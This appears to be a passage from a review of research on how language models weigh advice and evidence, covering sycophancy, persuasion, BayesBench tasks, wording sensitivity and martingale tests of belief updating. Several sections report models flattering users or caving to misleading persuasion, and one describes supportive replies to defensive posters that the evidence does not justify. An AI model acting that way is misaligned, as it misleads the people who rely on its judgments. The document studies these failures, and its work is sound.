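Hiding a model's first answer from it is the simplest correction, and in Gemma it removed the choice-supportive bias completely. But that bias had been the only thing limiting Gemma's overreaction to criticism. With the answer hidden, Gemma gave way to opposing advice 85.0% of the time and ended up 30 points less confident than it should have been. Hiding the answer therefore makes more sense for measuring a model's confidence than when the model is about to receive opposing advice.

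Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that six recent open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The researchers improved calibration by up to 26%, without retraining, by presenting the model's answer as the user's only when they asked the model for its confidence.

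Shapira and colleagues found that telling models not to be sycophantic made them follow users less but also made them follow reliable sources less, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four leading models). Differences between models show the same trade-off. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of users' suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus far ahead, even though Opus also passed up most of the good advice. In smaller open models, the researchers switched off a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, which also weakened the models' response to reliable corrections.

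Training can reward both behaviors at once. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how models respond to three rounds of persuasion. The persuasion was misleading if the model's initial answer was right and corrective if it was wrong. On knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 96.7% of its right answers and corrected 98.7% of its wrong ones, so it changed its answer almost every time in both cases. GPT-4o gave up 51.1% and corrected 85.3%, which shows some ability to tell good arguments from bad.

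They then trained Llama on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. They trained one version only to resist misleading arguments and another to accept correct ones as well. Only the second improved at both. Its accuracy on safety questions after three rounds of misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%.

Results on the safety questions may overstate how well the method works, because each question had exactly one safe answer and a model could do well by learning to pick the safe-looking option without weighing any arguments. The training also judged replies by the answer key, not by the quality of the argument or the reliability of the speaker. It could teach Llama to keep its correct answers, but not how far to trust an unfamiliar adviser on a question it can't answer. Examples with advisers of stated accuracy, like those in the latitude experiment, would be better for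 teaching that, because each would come with a Bayesian reference to train toward. A model could then learn to shift its answer a little for an adviser who is right 60% of the time and a lot for one who is right 95% of the time.

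## The same evidence in different words and formats

A model should give an adviser the same weight whether the prompt describes it as "60% accurate" or "right three times in five", because the two descriptions state the same facts and so have the same likelihood ratio. If the model's judgment of the adviser changes with the wording, at least one of its judgments is wrong, and a researcher can establish this without knowing the right answer.

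This reasoning fails when the wording is itself evidence, as a speaker's manner often is. Suppose a patient tells a medical assistant that the pain is the worst ever. Patients who report accurately say this in 60% of emergencies and 5% of minor cases, a likelihood ratio of 12. Patients who exaggerate say it in 90% of emergencies and 60% of minor cases, a ratio of 1.5. If 20% of cases are emergencies, the statement should raise the probability of an emergency to 75% for a patient who reports accurately and 27% for one who exaggerates. A clean test of rewording therefore changes the question or the instructions, which are not evidence about the counterpart, and keeps the counterpart's words the same.

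### Coins, films, quarrels and symptoms

In *BayesBench* (July 2026), Samanta and colleagues, most of them at Meta or Columbia University, varied both the format of the evidence and the speaker's manner. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. These models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

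In the simplest of the four tasks, the model sees up to 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next one. The Bayesian reference applies the counting formula from the escape-room example to heads, so after 75 heads in 100 flips the model should put the chance of heads at 74.5%.

The second task resembles the flight task. The model reads a new user's ratings of 50 films, with labels in place of the titles, and works out which of four types of viewer the user is. It also predicts the user's rating of another film.

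The third task uses 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model receives each story piece by piece and gives the probability that the poster was at fault. In the fourth task, a patient describes symptoms and the model chooses one of four levels of urgency. The patient may report accurately, exaggerate, understate the symptoms or insist on a self-diagnosis. These two tasks have no Bayesian reference, so the researchers compared the model's answers with the forum's verdicts and the dataset's urgency labels.

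### Canceling a preference for the letter A

Samanta and colleagues had the models answer by letter and measured the probability of each letter. A model's preference for a particular letter can distort this measure, as Llama's preference for A in the matrix game shows. The researchers therefore repeated each question with every outcome assigned to every letter in turn, and averaged the results.

Suppose a model would give heads a 60% chance if labels had no effect, but it adds 10 points to whichever option is labeled A. It gives heads 70% when heads is A and 50% when heads is B, and the average is 60%. Averaging removes the bias for any number of options if the bias adds a fixed amount at each position and each outcome appears once in each position. The added amounts sum to zero because the probabilities must total 100%, so they cancel in the average. Five options need only five versions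 of the question, compared with 120 for every possible order.

However, the bias cannot keep adding a fixed amount near 0% or 100%. If labeling an option A instead multiplies its odds by 4, a model that believes heads has a 90% chance will report 97% when heads is labeled A and 69% when tails is. Those reports average to 83%, but averaging the logarithms of their odds and converting back to a probability would recover the 90%.

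### Too little movement in small models, too much in large ones

In the coin task, the models usually moved their estimates in the right direction. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went much too far toward 0% or 100%.

The question format may explain some of the larger models' apparent over-updating. The models had to predict the next flip with a single letter. If heads has a 75% chance, the best prediction is always heads, so a model can give that letter a probability near 100% without overestimating the chance of heads. Asking for that chance as a number would help to show whether the model overestimates it.

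In the film task, the larger models were better at identifying the type of viewer but worse at predicting the rating. To match the reference, the smallest Llama would have to move 61% of its probability for the viewer's type and 28% for the rating. The largest would have to move 45% and 53%. The comparison with the reference is somewhat unfair, because the models saw only each type's average rating for each film, while the reference used the full range of ratings.

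The models' triage judgments also moved toward the extremes. When patients reported accurately, the models recognized emergencies reliably, but they also labeled 54% to 95% of merely urgent cases as emergencies. Caution could explain the false alarms, since missing an emergency is worse, but not why the larger models tended to downgrade patients who needed observation to routine care.

### One message or a hundred

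To test the effect of format, the researchers gave the models the same coin flips in two ways. In one, each question came in a fresh prompt with all the flips so far. In the other, the flips arrived one per message, with "Noted." recorded as the model's reply to each. The smaller models' beliefs could differ visibly between the two formats, but the difference shrank with model size.

Qwen 3B had the largest gap, so the researchers varied how many flips it received in each message. The table gives the model's average distance from the Bayesian reference.

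| Flips per message | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

The question also included the running totals of heads and tails, which are the formula's only inputs. Qwen's answers still depended on how the flips had arrived, even though it did not have to count or remember anything. This effect did not appear when each message contained a complete piece of a story, so it may matter more for an agent that reads a teammate's log entry by entry than for one that reads full reports.

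### Taking part in the conversation

In the forum task, the models either only read the pieces of the story or discussed them with the poster, played by a second copy of the same model. Discussing the story made them less likely to think the poster was at fault. The difference was greatest early on, when the story was mostly background, and it shrank for the larger models as more evidence arrived.

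By the end, taking part had made the models less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster was not. Only Qwen 14B and 32B became clearly less accurate overall when both kinds of case were weighted equally. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore miss most of the bias.

Only 14 of the 100 posters were at fault, so the results for them are uncertain. The models also had different instructions, which could have produced some of the sympathy. The passive model had to judge whether someone was in the wrong, while the active one had to hold a conversation, reflect back what it heard and not just agree. The active model could also see its own earlier replies, and a reassuring one might have influenced its later judgments. A study could separate these causes by using the same instructions in both conditions and hiding the earlier replies, as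 Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer.

In triage, taking part also lowered the probability that five of the seven models gave to the right level of urgency by 5 to 17 points, even when patients reported accurately. The two largest models showed no clear change.

### Guilty and defensive speakers

The simulated posters told their stories neutrally, blamed themselves or defended themselves. With equal weight given to posters who were at fault and posters who were not, the style made no clear difference to any model's final verdict, though this average could hide some effects. For posters who were at fault, the largest Llama's final probability of fault was 51% when the poster blamed themselves, 41% when the poster defended themselves and 36% when the poster was neutral. All three figures come from the same 14 posts.

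The style had a clearer effect on the models' replies. When a poster who was at fault expressed guilt, the models argued against the self-blame in 6% to 20% of replies, compared with at most 5% for the other styles, and praised the poster's character more often. They showed defensive posters more sympathy at the other party's expense. Another model judged that the evidence so far did not justify 72% of the supportive remarks made to defensive posters, 60% of those made to neutral ones and 56% of those made to guilty ones. A warm reply therefore does not reliably indicate what a model would conclude about the poster if asked.

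In triage, the patient's style was relevant to judging urgency. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 80%, but their errors about urgency hardly fell as symptoms accumulated. Errors fell for several medium and large models when the question included the model's own best guess about the style. Like Gemma with the flights, these models had inferred something useful about the other party but failed to apply it.

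### Rewording the story or the instructions

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) changes the wording more directly. Four models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned blame in 2,939 posts from the same forum, then judged altered versions of each post.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
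| One sentence of persuasion | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

(The system prompt is the part of the input that holds a developer's standing instructions.)

Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. When the researchers asked about each original post three times, the answers were not all the same for 8.3% of posts, so they concluded that the small edits had little effect beyond this noise. This comparison understates the effect of the edits, because each original post had three chances to produce a different answer and each edited version had only one. A single repeat of the original would probably have produced a different answer about 3% to 5% of the time, so even trivial edits seem to have had a small effect.

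The change of point of view is harder to interpret because a story told in the third person may seem more impartial than the narrator's own account, which could give the model reason to treat it differently. The last two changes add no evidence about the quarrel, so they are a better test. But the researchers measured them on only 100 posts, half of which GPT-4.1 had judged to be everyone's fault or nobody's. Those verdicts were the most likely to flip, so the rates for these two changes are not directly comparable with the others.

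Some of the persuasive sentences backfired. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models may treat self-defense as a sign of poor credibility. It could be reasonable to treat the narrator's manner as evidence in this way, but nobody has measured how much more often people who write this sentence are at fault.

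Wording can also affect how a model acts toward an opponent. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) gave models three descriptions of a bluffing game. Each player has a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high, which the opponent can challenge. With a secret number of 3 or less, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% under a minimal one. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time under all three. Only the original used the word "bluff", and the other two showed the range of allowed claims more prominently, so the descriptions were not perfectly equivalent. Still, a researcher who inferred GPT-4o-mini's belief about its opponent from its bluffing would get very different answers depending on the description.

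In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, five wordings of each instruction for judging answers and conversations rather than people. Agreement across the wordings averaged 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Human annotators given the same wordings reached 0.80.

Repeating one instruction five times gave agreement of 0.89, but only because the researchers had removed nearly all the randomness from the models' word choice. At a more ordinary setting, agreement between repeats was 0.39, about as low as with reworded instructions. The noise in a model's judgments must therefore be measured at the settings the agent will use.

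A good judge should ignore rewording that preserves meaning but respond to rewording that changes it. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording scenarios in ways that affected their meaning shifted people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, but GPT-4's by only 0.42.

### Separating an update from the noise

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how much a missed deadline changes a model's belief that a teammate is unreliable. The researcher writes four versions of the question and asks each in three separate conversations. The first version contains only the teammate's background. The second adds a control message with no relevant news, such as a change of meeting room. The third replaces the control message with one of similar length and tone that reports the missed deadline.

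| Version of the question | Background only | Control message | Missed deadline | Effect of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 17% | 22% | +5 |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 38% | +11 |
| 3 | 18% | 22% | 27% | +5 |
| 4 | 22% | 22% | 33% | +11 |
| Average | 20% | 22% | 30% | +8 |

Rewording alone shifts the answer by up to 12 points, while the missed deadline shifts it by 8 on average. If the researcher used version 2 before the deadline and version 1 after it, the missed deadline would seem to lower suspicion by 4 points, and with the order reversed it would seem to raise suspicion by 24. Using one version throughout avoids this problem, but the measured effect would be 5 or 11 points depending on the version, and the researcher couldn't tell which was typical.

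Comparing the last two conditions within each version removes most of the effect of wording, along with the 2 points that the model added just because another message had arrived. Averaging the four differences gives the 8-point update. With only four versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 13.5 points, so a real experiment would need more versions. It should also reword the message about the deadline and repeat each question several times.

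If a missed deadline has a likelihood ratio of 3, then by Bayes' rule it should raise a 22% suspicion to 46%. The model reached only 30%, as if the ratio were 1.5, so it under-updated.

Averaging answers across versions of the instructions describes the model, but an agent in use usually gets only one version. Its developer also needs to know how much the answers vary between versions, or has to combine several. Subasic and colleagues report that combining versions selectively gave 86% of the stability of using all five, at about twice the cost of a single prompt instead of five times.

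### A check that needs no right answer

The last step of this procedure and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient both require a known likelihood ratio. The martingale test works without one because it relies only on the principle that a rational agent's next change of mind should not be predictable from its current belief.

*Martingale Score* turns this principle into a regression across many questions:

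change in belief = M × current belief + constant

For a rational agent, M should be 0. A positive M means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, and a negative M means they tend to move in the opposite direction.

The four agents from the missed-deadline example show what the test can detect. Suppose each agent judges two groups of teammates, one with 20% unreliable and the other with 80%, and starts with the correct probability for each group. The table gives the average belief after one task.

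| How the agent updates | Average belief, starting from 20% | Average belief, starting from 80% | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Square root of the likelihood ratio | 19.3% | 80.9% | +0.03 |
| Bayes' rule | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Square of the likelihood ratio | 23.6% | 74.6% | −0.15 |

The signs distinguish under-updating from over-updating, and the calculation does not use the truth about any individual teammate. An agent that ignores all evidence also scores 0, so passing the test does not show that an agent learns. An agent with wrong starting beliefs can fail even if it updates correctly, because its beliefs will drift toward the truth.

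*Martingale Score* applied the test to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, as they reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model rated the belief expressed at each stage. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. Asking the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. In forecasting, setups with scores further from 0 tended to be less accurate.

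*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same principle to a model that generates a series of answers with no outside evidence. The model's belief should not drift systematically as the answers accumulate. This is a longer version of the control message, since a model that becomes suspicious of its teammate from its own answers alone has learned nothing new about that teammate.

Noise can make even a perfect Bayesian fail the martingale test. If one reading happens to be too high, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a belief swinging back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, derived the size of this effect. For a rational agent, the measured score will be

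M = −(variance of the noise) / (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the noise)

Suppose true beliefs about different teammates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and random changes in wording add noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. This is about as much noise as in the four-version example. M will then be −25/250, or −0.10, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the agent over-updates.

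The correction requires a third reading. The researcher predicts the next change from the reading before the current one, because that earlier reading's error is unrelated to the errors in the change. In simulations with a perfect Bayesian, this moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002, which was not significantly different from 0. Noise also adds twice its variance, at each step, to the result of the test that compares movement with the fall in uncertainty.

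After correcting for noise, Akke and colleagues found that five leading models, including GPT-5.4, over-reacted to new data when choosing experiments in chemistry and biology. The models' beliefs moved most after the first results. *Martingale Score* reports entrenchment, but it examined models reasoning mainly without new outside evidence, so the two findings are compatible. Noise does not explain the entrenchment, because it lowers M rather than raising it.

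Neither study tested judgments of other agents, but the principle applies to those judgments too. In Shi and colleagues' token game, Claude's trust in its teammates started at the lowest possible score, so it could only rise. If Claude thought its teammates might start keeping their word, its first score should have been higher.
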